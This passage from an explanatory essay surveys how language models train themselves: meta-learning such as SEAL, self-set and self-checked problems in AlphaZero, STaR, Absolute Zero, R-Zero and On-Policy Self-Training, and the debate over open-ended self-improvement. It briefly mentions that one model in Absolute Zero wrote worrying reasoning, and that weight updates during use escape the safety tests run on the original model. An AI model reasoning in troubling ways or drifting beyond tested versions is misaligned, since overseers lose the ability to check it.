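SEAL applies the two loops to a language model's weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. The model reads a passage and writes several "self-edits", which here are lists of the passage's implications. The inner loop trains the model on each list separately. Each updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and an answer key provides the score. The outer loop trains the model to write more self-edits like the one that led to the best score.

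They tested this with a model of seven billion weights, on passages from a standard set of reading-comprehension questions:

| Training material | Accuracy, one passage at a time | Accuracy, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
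| Passage and the model's own notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the raw passages barely helped, although the model could understand them well when they were in its prompt. To learn the facts, it had to train on them in several forms. Two rounds of the outer loop, with 50 passages each, raised accuracy from 39.7% to 47.0%, and further rounds added less and less. By the test of experience, this is learning to learn, because the model now learns more from a single unfamiliar passage. Some of the improvement may come simply from the notes becoming more detailed, since Zweiger and colleagues found that just asking for longer notes also helped.

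In a second experiment, a model with one billion weights solved puzzles about coloured grids from a few examples. Each self-edit specified how to vary the examples (by rotating or flipping them, say) and set options such as the learning rate. With five self-edits for each of eight test puzzles, 8 of 40 (20%) led to a correct answer before the outer loop and 29 of 40 (72.5%) after it. Zweiger and colleagues had chosen puzzles that this small model could solve with the right settings, and with settings chosen by people it solved all of them. So the result shows that the model learned to configure its own training, but not that it can solve such puzzles in general.

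SEAL's model also gradually lost accuracy on earlier passages as it learned new ones. The outer loop's reward did not discourage this because it covered only the current passage. The outer loop is also slow. Scoring a single self-edit requires training and testing a model, which took 30 to 45 seconds, so a round of 250 self-edits would take two to three hours if run one after another.

### The regress of levels

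Each of these systems improves a part that people used to design, but each has another part above it that doesn't improve.

| System | What changes during a new task | What the outer loop changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | Activations | The network's weights | Outer training algorithm, kinds of task, reward |
| Learning from a prompt | Activations | The model's weights | Pretraining method, design of the network |
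| DiscoRL | The agent's weights | The meta-network | Method of adjusting the meta-network, choice of games |
| SEAL | The model's weights | How the model writes self-edits | Method of training on self-edits, questions and answer key |

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, but that SEAL limits it to training data and settings for a fixed update method.

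A third loop could improve the second, and another AI system could design that loop. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), language models propose changes to reinforcement learning algorithms, and the evolved versions improved on a standard algorithm by a median of about 40% across 17 control tasks. But the third loop is then fixed, and adding a fourth would leave the fourth fixed instead.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, has tried since the 1980s to avoid this ladder by making a system apply to itself. In his 1987 thesis, programs that alter other programs could themselves be altered and selected. In 1993 he described a recurrent network with extra outputs that can change any of its weights and extra inputs that carry the weights' current values. Those weights include the ones that control the changes, so in principle the network can change how it changes itself, without a separate network for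 each level. Zweiger and colleagues call self-referential networks a natural extension of meta-learning.

Even that network can't alter the number of its units, or the mechanism that turns an output into a change of weight. Something also has to choose the starting weights, because a network with random ones would make random changes to itself. Schmidhuber chose them by ordinary gradient descent, using a measure of success from outside the network. A system that could also rewrite its measure of success would still run on some hardware, and it would no longer be clear what counted as an improvement.

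A fixed top level doesn't have to limit ability much. A computer chip's basic instructions never change, yet it can run programs its designers never imagined. In these experiments, the fixed measure of success seems more limiting than the fixed machinery. RL² stopped improving after the two attempts its reward covered, and SEAL forgot old passages because its reward didn't measure whether it retained them.

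### Learning while in use

Finishing an algebra course changes how a person reads an equation, so they can start calculus without rereading the algebra textbook. A language model with frozen weights has to process the textbook, or notes on it, again in every new conversation.

A longer context window delays the point at which a system starts to lose what it has read. *Lifelong In-Context Learning with Transformers Requires Parametric Forms of Attention* (2026) argues that any fixed hardware eventually runs out of room, because a standard language model keeps an entry in memory for every token it has read. The system then has to discard or compress old material, and it loses detail either way. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) adds that a larger window doesn't make anything last beyond the context, but concedes that a rule written in plain language can work perfectly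 well while it is in the context. Notes should therefore be good at storing facts and explicit rules, but they are probably much worse at storing skills that are hard to put into words.

Agents that store what they learn in notes can also forget it. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) tested agents that rewrite their own instructions, memories and tools while the model's weights stay frozen. In one experiment, an agent practised 50 tasks where it had to ask the user for missing information, then 50 where the user had already supplied everything and needless questions counted against it. One method, which rewrites a shared set of instructions, raised accuracy on the first kind of task from 54% to 69%. By the end of the second block, accuracy on the first kind had fallen to 56% because the new lessons had displaced the old ones. Across four such experiments,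 the three methods tested ended between 1.4 and 3.7 percentage points above where they had started.

*Continual Learning Exam (2026)* tested agents on longer and more realistic work, using 120 series of five professional assignments each. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and later assignments draw on what it could have learned from earlier ones. The agents could keep notes and skills between assignments, but their weights stayed frozen. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the series, even with feedback and a second try after each failure. This works out to 28 finished series and an average of only 1.6 assignments passed in each of the other 92. The scores reflect both learning and existing ability, since a capable agent with no memory might also pass many assignments.

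The paper introducing the exam places current agents mostly on the lowest of five levels, where preset rules determine what an agent keeps from its experience, with some signs of the second, where the agent decides for itself.

Simple methods of changing the weights during use, the obvious alternative, don't work yet. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) found that letting a model of 27 billion weights see only the last 2,000 tokens of a document, instead of all of it, lowered its scores on five benchmarks by between 8 and 47 percentage points. Updating the weights on the whole document first recovered essentially none of that loss. This agrees with SEAL's result for training on raw passages, and suggests that a model has to rework new material before training on it helps much. *Position* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the context handles fast adaptation and occasional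 weight updates store what is worth keeping. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) notes another drawback of such updates, which is that safety tests and other checks apply only to the version of the model that went through them.

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (March 2026) propose a more thorough redesign. They write that today's models learn "essentially nothing" after release. This is too strong if learning from a prompt counts, but their complaint is about lasting change. Engineers now choose the data, decide when to switch from imitation to trial and error, and judge the results. A child does much of this without help. Given a new toy, a child might try it out, watch another child use it, or stop and think.

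One proposed design has three parts. System A learns by observing, and builds a model that predicts what will happen next. System B learns by acting and seeing what follows. System M, the controller, uses signals such as uncertainty and prediction error to decide which system should learn, from what data, and when to replay old memories. If a robot's predictions about an object kept failing, for example, System M could have the robot handle the object and pass the results to System A.

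The three parts depend on one another, so it is hard to get any of them started. Dupoux and colleagues suggest an outer loop modelled on evolution. A set of numbers *φ*, similar to a genome, specifies the starting state of Systems A and B and the whole of System M:

(*A*<sub>0</sub>, *B*<sub>0</sub>, *M*) = Init(*φ*)

(*A*<sub>*i*+1</sub>, *B*<sub>*i*+1</sub>) = Update(*M*, *A<sub>i</sub>*, *B<sub>i</sub>*, environment)

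The second line repeats throughout the agent's life, and the outer loop then adjusts *φ* to improve a measure of how well that life went. *M* has no subscript because it never changes during a life. Dupoux and colleagues admit that this may seem extreme, because people pick up new ways of learning at school, but they think a fixed controller could support such learning by directing attention to teachers and language. People would still design the environments and the measure of success.

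The proposal describes a design but reports no experiments. Its outer loop gets only one measurement from each simulated lifetime, and its designers expect it to need millions of lifetimes. They think fully autonomous learning across many subjects is probably decades away, but they give no calculation for that estimate.

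## Setting one's own problems and marking one's own answers

Most systems that teach themselves use a similar loop. Something proposes a problem, the model attempts it, and a verifier judges the attempts. Training makes the good attempts more likely, and the loop repeats with the improved model. Yang and colleagues describe the cycle more generally as gathering and selecting data, updating the model on it, and refining the model's answers in use, with automatic evaluation throughout.

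In the Countdown experiment, people chose the puzzles and wrote the checker, and the model only attempted the puzzles. Later methods give the model more of these jobs. Letting it set problems is safer than letting it mark answers. A wrong mark teaches the model something false, whereas a badly chosen problem mostly wastes computing power, because the model learns nothing from puzzles that it always or never solves.

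### Chess, shogi and Go

Board games suit this loop because their rules settle who has won. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself. A neural network takes in a position, gives a probability for each move and estimates who will win. A search uses these outputs to look several moves ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict both the search's choices and the result of the game, which makes the next search stronger.

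People gave AlphaZero the rules, the design of its network and search, and a lot of computing power, but no human games. It began with random moves. Silver and colleagues report that within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and that it convincingly beat a world-champion program in each.

Self-play also keeps the difficulty suitable. A beginner who loses every game to a grandmaster gets little information from the results. AlphaZero's opponent is always about as strong as AlphaZero, so its games stay close as it improves, and nobody has to design a curriculum. The rules also determine the result of the millionth game as reliably as the first, even if no human understands the moves. Few other subjects have such a reliable way to score results.

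### Known answers

For questions in ordinary language, the nearest substitute is an answer key. *STaR* used GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. People supplied the questions, the answers and a few worked examples. GPT-J wrote the rest of the reasoning, and the method kept the reasoning that led to the known answers.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the trained model scored 72.5%. The same model scored 36.6% when prompted with a few examples and 60.0% when trained to give answers directly. A model 30 times larger, trained on the answers, scored 73.0%, so *STaR* nearly matched it by training a small model on reasoning that the model had generated itself.

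An answer key checks only the final answer. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 40% of a set of five-option questions and guesses on the rest. Its guesses will be right on another 12% of the questions, so nearly a quarter of the answers that pass the check (12 of every 52) will come with bad reasoning. The set of questions is also fixed, so someone has to find harder ones once the model solves them all reliably.

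### Problems checked by running code

Absolute Zero removes the need for a stock of questions by having one model both set and solve programming tasks, each with its program, input or output missing. The prompt for a new task includes six earlier ones and a request for something different. For two of the three kinds of task, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs them to find the output, so the model doesn't need to know the answer to its own question. For example, it can write a program that reverses a list, adds up every second number and squares the result, even if it can't reliably work out what the program returns.

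A proposed program has to run without errors, give the same output when run twice and avoid a list of forbidden modules. When the model has to find a missing input, any input that produces the right output counts as correct. When it has to write the missing program, it sees only half of the input-output pairs and its program must also work on the hidden half, which makes it hard to succeed by just listing the examples.

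Zhao and colleagues started the loop with one program, which returns its input unchanged. The table gives average percentage scores on three programming tests and six mathematics tests.

| Model | Code before | Code after | Maths before | Maths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion weights | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion weights | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
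| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion weights | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

Averaged over code and mathematics, the three Qwen models gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, with the larger models gaining more. The 7-billion-weight model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had chosen. The Llama model gained only 3.2 points, less than another group had achieved by training it on human-chosen problems. It also occasionally wrote reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found worrying.

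Mathematics improved more than programming, which is surprising because all the practice was in code. This may be partly because the starting scores understated what the models could do. The 14-billion-weight model began with a lower mathematics score than the 7-billion-weight one, which is odd if the score measures knowledge. The tests are also noisy. Two of the six have only 30 questions each, so one more correct answer raises the score on that test by 3.3 points.

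### Majority answers instead of a checker

Python can't check a question about geometry or history unless someone first turns it into code. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without any outside checker. They start with two copies of one model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. The solver answers each question ten times, and they treat its most common answer as correct.

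In each round, the challenger trains for five steps against a frozen solver, then writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps each question on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree. More agreement suggests that the question is too easy, and less suggests that it is too hard or doesn't make sense. The solver then trains for 15 steps to give the majority answers.

People still supply the pretrained model and write a detailed prompt, instructing the challenger to act as an expert setter of competition mathematics and to aim for problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. Huang and colleagues compared three rounds of this method with a version in which the challenger wrote questions but was never trained, using average scores over seven mathematics tests.

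| Model | Before | Untrained challenger | Trained challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion weights | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion weights | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

These figures come from the paper's main table. The abstract gives the first model's gain as 6.5 points instead of 7.4. The same model's average score on three tests of general reasoning rose from 26.3 to 31.2, but the paper lists two starting scores for one of those tests (50.6 and 37.4), so the size of that gain is uncertain.

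When the first model was trained on human-labelled mathematics problems instead, its average mathematics score was about the same. Running R-Zero first and then training on the human-labelled problems gave a score 2.35 points higher than training on those problems alone. Self-made questions therefore seem to help even where human data exists.

When one model both wrote and answered the questions, as in Absolute Zero, it did worse. Its best score was 47.3, against 49.1 for the two-model version in the same comparison, and in the first round 63% of its majority answers were right, against 71%. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Overconfidence would matter less in Absolute Zero, because Python supplies the correct answers.

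Researchers have tried other substitutes for an answer key. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that trains alongside the challenger and solver. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three different models answer a question from an existing dataset one after another, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. Each earlier model then trains on its own answer, with a larger update if that answer did little to make the reference more predictable. It isn't obvious why this should help, since a larger update on a poor answer would seem to reinforce it. Still, average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points for models with one to two billion weights.

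### What a problem-setter earns

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both train the part that writes questions, so they need a formula for how good a question is. Let *p* be the share of attempts that succeed. In Absolute Zero, the reward for proposing a task is

*r* = 1 − *p* if *p* is strictly between 0 and 1, and *r* = 0 otherwise.

In R-Zero it is

*r* = 1 − 2 |*p* − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that closely resemble others in the same batch.

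| Share of attempts solved | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a setter in Absolute Zero proposes four tasks, one from each row, for an average reward of 0.15. Training makes the setter more likely to propose tasks like those that score above the average, and less likely to propose tasks like those that score below it. It will therefore propose more tasks like the half-solved one and fewer like the other three, even the one that earned 0.1.

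As the solver practises, the setter's rewards change. Once the solver succeeds 90% of the time on a task it used to solve half the time, the reward for proposing that task falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and when it never fails, the reward is zero. Some tasks that the solver always failed now succeed occasionally, so proposing them starts to earn a reward. The setter therefore has to propose harder tasks to keep earning the same reward, even though it has no definition of difficulty. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains a setter and a solver to answer questions with an outside search engine, relies on the same effect.

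The two formulas aim at different levels of difficulty. Absolute Zero's reward keeps rising as tasks get harder, then drops to zero if every attempt fails. It estimates *p* from eight attempts, so a very hard task will usually earn nothing. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the average reward is

(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>

where the second term accounts for the times when all eight attempts fail. This is largest, at about 0.65, when *p* is about 26%. A task that the solver gets right 1% of the time earns only 0.07 on average. Absolute Zero therefore favours tasks that the solver gets right about one time in four, while R-Zero favours an even split.

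Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for aiming at problems the solver gets right 50% of the time. The solver's reward is 1 or 0, so if it succeeds with probability *p*, the variance of its reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and zero at 0% and 100%. They cite a result that this variance, divided by a constant, is a lower bound on how far the solver is from an ideal one. This is a reason to avoid problems the solver always or never gets right, but it doesn't show that 50% is best, because the distance itself may peak at a different success rate from its lower bound.

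R-Zero also cannot measure the share of attempts that are correct, so its *p* is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. Even ten different answers give a *p* of 10% and a reward of 0.2. A question that splits the solver evenly between two wrong answers earns the full reward, whereas in Absolute Zero a task that is never solved earns nothing. An ambiguous question with two reasonable readings might also earn R-Zero's full reward. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts R-Zero to questions about images, objects that the reward measures only how confused the solver is. A question can be confusing without teaching the solver anything or, in that paper's setting, without leading it to practise using its tools.

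There is some evidence that the problems get harder. In Absolute Zero, the proposed programs became more complex and more varied during training, though the reward measures neither property. Huang and colleagues gave the first-round solver 200 questions from each of three rounds and marked its answers against those of GPT-4o, a stronger model. The solver's accuracy fell from 59% on the first round's questions to 53% on the second's and 47% on the third's. Harder questions would explain this, but so would an increase in badly worded questions or in mistakes by GPT-4o. The majority answers also became less accurate, falling from 79% to 63%.

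Training the setter matters less than one might expect, apparently because a pretrained model can write usable problems without much practice. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver in a version of Absolute Zero on a 7-billion-weight model, the average score was 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method and 39.8 before any training. In R-Zero, training the challenger accounted for about two thirds of the 4-billion-weight model's gain in mathematics but only a third of the 8-billion-weight Qwen model's.

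Variety also seems to matter. Absolute Zero lost 3.0 points when the prompt no longer showed the model its earlier tasks, and R-Zero lost 3.3 points in mathematics without its penalty for repetition. Without such measures, a setter that finds one type of question at the right difficulty can earn a high reward by repeating it, which gives the solver very little to learn from.

### Questions written from a list of topics

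R-Zero's solver learns only whether its answer matched the majority. The model might have written a whole solution while composing the question, and that solution contains much more information. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, Google and Ulm University, October 2026) introduces a way to use it.

The model receives only the name of a topic, such as "college mathematics" or "rate, time, and distance word problems". It writes a question, a worked solution and an answer. Then come two filters:

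- The model solves the question again without seeing its solution, and solves a paraphrase of it as well. If either answer differs from the original one, the system drops the question.
- The current model answers the question several times. If every answer matches the original, the question is too easy and the system drops it.

The setter gets no reward for setting problems, but the second filter has much the same effect as one, because the questions it lets through get harder as the model improves.

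Training uses self-distillation. Ordinary distillation trains a small "student" model to match the next-token probabilities of a larger "teacher". Here the teacher is nearly the same model as the student, but with the worked solution added to its prompt.

Suppose the problem is to find the average speed of a van that drives 120 km at 60 km/h and returns at 40 km/h. The outward trip takes two hours and the return three, so the answer is 240 ÷ 5 = 48 km/h. The student, given only the problem, writes "The average speed is" and gives a high probability to continuing with (60 + 40) ÷ 2. The teacher, given the same text and the solution, gives more probability to 240 ÷ 5. Training shifts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at this token and every other token in the student's answer, whereas reinforcement learning would have given one score for the whole attempt.

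The teacher also changes, but slowly. After each update, its weights become 95% of their old values plus 5% of the student's, which smooths out the effect of a bad batch. When the teacher instead copied the student's weights each time, nearly all the improvement disappeared.

Sick and colleagues tested small Gemma 4 models in the 2-billion and 4-billion size classes. The table gives averages over three multiple-choice tests: MMLU (school and university subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text). The rows with a chain of thought also include GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The R-Zero results come from the team's own version of the method. The last column shows self-distillation with human-written questions and solutions.

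| Model | Before | R-Zero | On-Policy Self-Training | With human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-billion class, direct answers | 38.3 | 41.8 | 45.6 | 46.6 |
| 2-billion class, chain of thought | 58.4 | 61.6 | 63.0 | 62.8 |
| 4-billion class, direct answers | 46.1 | 47.0 | 52.2 | 54.3 |
| 4-billion class, chain of thought | 71.3 | 72.9 | 76.0 | 75.3 |

Training on self-made questions worked about as well as training on human ones when the models wrote out their reasoning, and a bit worse when they didn't. An older model, Qwen3 with four billion weights, improved from 66.7 to 72.7 on the same four tests.

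In this comparison, the smaller model gained 10.2 points on MMLU when it answered directly, from 37.5% to 47.7%. But before training it already scored 69.9% when it could reason first, and training raised that score by only 1.2 points. Much of the 10.2-point gain may therefore come from knowledge that the model could already reach by reasoning and can now use in direct answers. This doesn't explain all the results, since the larger model gained 4.1 points on MMLU even with a chain of thought.

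The method also tolerates wrong solutions well. Sick and colleagues turned off both filters and replaced 75% of the answers with wrong ones. The smaller model still scored 40.8% on MMLU, above its starting point, while a model that imitated the same generated answers fell to 33.1%. They attribute this to the teacher treating the solution as a hint, so it can still prefer a different step if the hint looks implausible. But in another experiment, the model scored 40.6% with no worked solutions at all, apparently because learning from a slowly changing average of itself helps a little. So when most of the answers were wrong, the solutions may have contributed almost nothing, though they also did little harm.

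People do little of the work, but what they do is aimed at the tests. Sick and colleagues used the tests' subject categories as topics where they could, and asked for four-option questions like those in the tests. They tried several numbers of rounds and settled on seven, which gave the best MMLU score, so they probably used the test's answer key to help decide when to stop. They list deciding when to stop without labels as a problem for future work.

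Practice on some topics affected performance on others. The smaller model gained 5.1 points on MMLU when its only topics were word problems and text continuations. It lost 8.5 points on a harder mathematics test, which no topic had targeted, when its topics were MMLU subjects and text continuations.

Sick and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only amplify what a model already knows. The filters test whether the model gives consistent answers, so a misconception that it repeats when it reads the paraphrase can pass the first filter. The second filter removes the misconception only if the model is also consistent in all its later attempts. If the model sometimes gets the question right, the misconception goes into the training data as the reference solution.

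## How far learning can go without outside correction

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes argues that learning without outside correction can be open-ended, at least for humans. His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who learn more mathematics although nobody marks their work. R-Zero, which trains on its own majority answers, has so far shown much more limited gains.

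### Three ingredients of progress

Byrnes thinks open-ended progress requires generation, selection and accumulation. In evolution, mutation generates variants, survival selects among them, and later variants build on the survivors. In science, people propose ideas, drop the ones that don't hold up, and build on the rest. Without selection, a system can't separate its good ideas from its bad ones, and without accumulation, it has to start again from the same place each time.

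Selection can rely on new evidence from outside, on internal judgement, or, as in most research, on both. Byrnes calls this judgement discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible, elegant, and consistent with itself and with what one already knows. Natural selection uses only outside evidence. People can do mathematics in a locked building using only discernment, and they developed nearly all of modern mathematics without proof assistants, the programs that check every step of a formal proof.

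Discernment can also improve without any outside source of truth. People who think about mathematics for years get better at telling which ideas are plausible and important. By contrast, the answers R-Zero chose by majority vote became less accurate over three rounds, partly because the questions got harder.

But mathematics is a favourable example because a careful reader can check a written proof line by line, which gives the isolated mathematicians something close to a proof assistant. Economists isolated for a month might produce more theories without gaining any knowledge. But checking proofs doesn't explain how mathematicians choose good definitions or worthwhile conjectures, and Byrnes's argument is strongest on this point.

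A person who sees that an idea is wrong can drop it for good, and the next edition of the textbook leaves it out. Byrnes thought that the public language models of early 2025 accumulated very little in this way. They could correct a mistake while working, but the correction disappeared with the context window. Self-training makes lasting changes to the weights, which means bad judgements last too, so it depends more heavily on good selection.

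### Judgement or data

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects the idea that AI abilities will suddenly take off as human abilities did in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He thinks the human take-off had causes specific to evolution, where most of what an animal learns dies with it.

Byrnes quotes Pope as saying that self-directed learning basically requires a generator-verifier gap, meaning that the agent is better at recognising good outputs than at producing them. Such an agent can produce many outputs, score them and train on the best. Byrnes agrees that this is part of how self-directed learning works, but thinks it leaves out how the agent gets better at judging.

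Pope and Byrnes disagree more sharply about data. Pope suggested that one of the few ways AI progress could become very fast is for AI systems to seek out new training data, for example by running biology experiments much faster than human scientists do. Byrnes takes this to mean that outside evidence is the bottleneck, so that we could measure how far an AI had gone beyond human knowledge by counting its experiments and training runs. He calls that "complete nonsense". In his view, evidence is necessary, but discernment drives and directs progress. Some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, and some answers could already be found in published papers that nobody has analysed well.

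Both views could be partly right. Suppose an average researcher needs 100 experiments to settle a question, run one after another at a week each. Someone with much better judgement might need only 10. That would save 90 weeks, but the remaining experiments would still take 10 weeks, however fast the researcher thinks. The minimum number of experiments depends on how much of the answer existing knowledge already implies.

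### Whether a closed system can gain information

A theorem called the data processing inequality seems to rule out learning in a closed system. Let *W* be the facts about the world, *D* a model's training data, and *M* whatever the model later works out from that data alone. Then

*I*(*W*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *D*)

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Nothing the model does with its data can increase the information it has about the world.

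*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that results like this appear to make synthetic data worthless, but gives AlphaZero as a counterexample. AlphaZero learned a great deal from rules and an algorithm that are both easy to describe.

The theorem still holds, but it ignores how much computation an observer can do. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so an observer with unlimited computing power could deduce from them everything that AlphaZero learned. For any other observer, the rules don't contain that knowledge in a usable form. The paper therefore defines "epiplexity" as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Another of its examples is Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. An unlimited observer could simulate every cell, but a limited one does better by learning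 about the moving shapes that emerge, even though these aren't in the rules.

The same distinction appears in much smaller problems. Finding the prime factors of 8,051, which are 83 and 97, takes most people some time with a pencil but requires no further information. Suppose instead that someone flips a bent coin ten times and gets seven heads. The natural estimate of the chance of heads is 70%, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Thinking longer about those ten flips won't shrink the error, and halving it takes about 40 flips in total.

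Most scientific questions fall somewhere between those that computation alone can answer, such as what a number's factors are, and those that require observation, such as how a coin landed. Known physical laws imply a great deal of chemistry, for example, but the calculations often take so much computation that it is quicker to run the experiment. A measurement then reduces the computation needed, and a system with more computing power or better methods needs fewer measurements. But it can't work out facts that its data don't determine, such as how many people visited a shop yesterday.

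The data processing inequality limits the kinds of things a closed system can learn, but leaves a huge amount to learn in mathematics and in the unexamined consequences of existing data. The system also has to recognise a right answer when it finds one.

### The gap between judging and producing

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this requirement into a formula. Let *J*(*f*) be the average quality of the outputs of a model *f*. A verifier *g* scores the outputs, and *f<sub>g</sub>* stands for the same model after filtering or reweighting its outputs by those scores. The generator-verifier gap is then

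gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f<sub>g</sub>*) − *J*(*f*)

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly on its first attempt. If it writes eight answers to each question and picks the one it rates highest, it is right 52% of the time. Training on the chosen answers might raise its first-attempt accuracy to about 52%, but further improvement would require its chosen answers to be more accurate than its new first attempts. If the model rates its confident mistakes highest, so that its chosen answers are right less than 40% of the time, training on them makes it worse.

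The gap depends on both a model's size and how it judges its own answers. When Qwen 1.5 models used one quick form of self-judgement on school-level word problems, Song and colleagues found a positive gap for the models with 1.8, 4, 7 and 72 billion weights, but a negative gap for those with 14 and 32 billion. When the models reasoned before judging, the gap was small but positive for all six.

Feng and colleagues measured gaps between models. The best judge of a model's answers was usually another model. Their peer-predictive training, in which three models learn from a shared final answer, reduced the largest gaps by 26% to 40%. On simple arithmetic problems, the Llama model started at 51.0% and scored 51.2%, 52.6%, 56.0%, 60.1% and 58.7% after successive passes through the data. Gains tended to level off across models and tests, as expected if training uses up the gap.

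The theory that Feng and colleagues give is more optimistic than these results. They write *s<sub>i</sub>* for the ability of model *i* and *v* for the strength of the group's judgement, both between 0 and 1, and assume that

d*s<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = *α*(1 − *s<sub>i</sub>*) max(*v* − *s<sub>i</sub>*, 0)

d*v*/d*t* = *β*(1 − *v*) max<sub>*j*</sub> *s<sub>j</sub>*

They prove that every model that starts below the final level of judgement rises to that level. In the second equation, judgement improves until it is perfect, provided that at least one model starts with some ability, so every model ends up perfect too. But the equations assume that judgement improves whenever the models have any ability, which is what is in doubt.

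### Sharpening what a model half knows

A gap can exist because a model already leans towards the right answer but doesn't give it reliably. Training the model on its own judgements then makes it give that answer more consistently, which researchers call sharpening.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out the mathematics for majority-vote training. If *p* is the probability of the majority answer, an ideal update changes it to

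*p*′ = *p* e<sup>1/*β*</sup> / (*p* e<sup>1/*β*</sup> + 1 − *p*)

where *β* controls how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant. If the constant is 2, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 57%, 73% and 84% over three updates. Real updates cover only part of that distance, but He and colleagues prove that the probability still approaches 100%, provided that each update makes progress and the majority answer never changes.

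As in the five-vote calculation, enough training makes the model always right where its favourite answer is right, and always wrong where it isn't.

To see whether this happens in practice, He and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. Training changed whether the model's most probable answer was right on only three problems. On the other 22, it only raised the probability of the answer that was already most probable. Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern with the knight-and-knave puzzles. Self-training raised accuracy at the first attempt, but hardly changed the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right.

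Sharpening can teach a model more than it may seem to, because small improvements at each step multiply over a long argument. If a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the proof 11% of the time. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the proof 90% of the time. For a 30-step proof, the same improvement raises the success rate from about one in 800 to three in four. A model that already favors the right choice at every step could therefore solve problems that had seemed far beyond it, though sharpening won't supply a step that the model has no tendency to take.

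Sharpening can also carry over between problems. He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems for which its most confident attempts were mostly wrong. Its answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right, apparently because the model became more decisive in general and already leaned towards the correct answers on those two. The test was favourable, because training directly on those two problems had also changed the model's answers from wrong to right.

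### A search for coherent answers

Sharpening treats each question on its own, whereas the locked-up mathematicians also compare their ideas with one another. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that several self-improvement methods work by finding answers that fit together. They define the coherence of a set of answers *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, … as

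*χ* = Σ<sub>*n*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*a<sub>n</sub>* | *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*n*−1</sub>)

Each term measures how well the model could predict an answer from the answers before it. The sum is higher when the answers follow a common pattern, and −*χ* is roughly the number of bits needed to write them all down.

In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on burgers, 35% mustard and 35% something else. For chips, the figures are 30% mayonnaise, 35% ketchup and 35% something else. Someone who guesses the most likely sauce for each food separately will never guess mayonnaise. But everyone who uses mayonnaise on one food also uses it on the other, and everyone else chooses the two sauces independently. Mayonnaise on both therefore has a probability of 30%, while mustard on burgers with ketchup on chips has a probability of only 17.5%.

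Comparing all possible sets of answers takes too much computation, so Qiu and colleagues start with rough answers and rewrite them repeatedly, with other current answers in the prompt. They show that a debate between two copies of a model is an exact instance of this procedure, and that simple forms of self-training approximate it.

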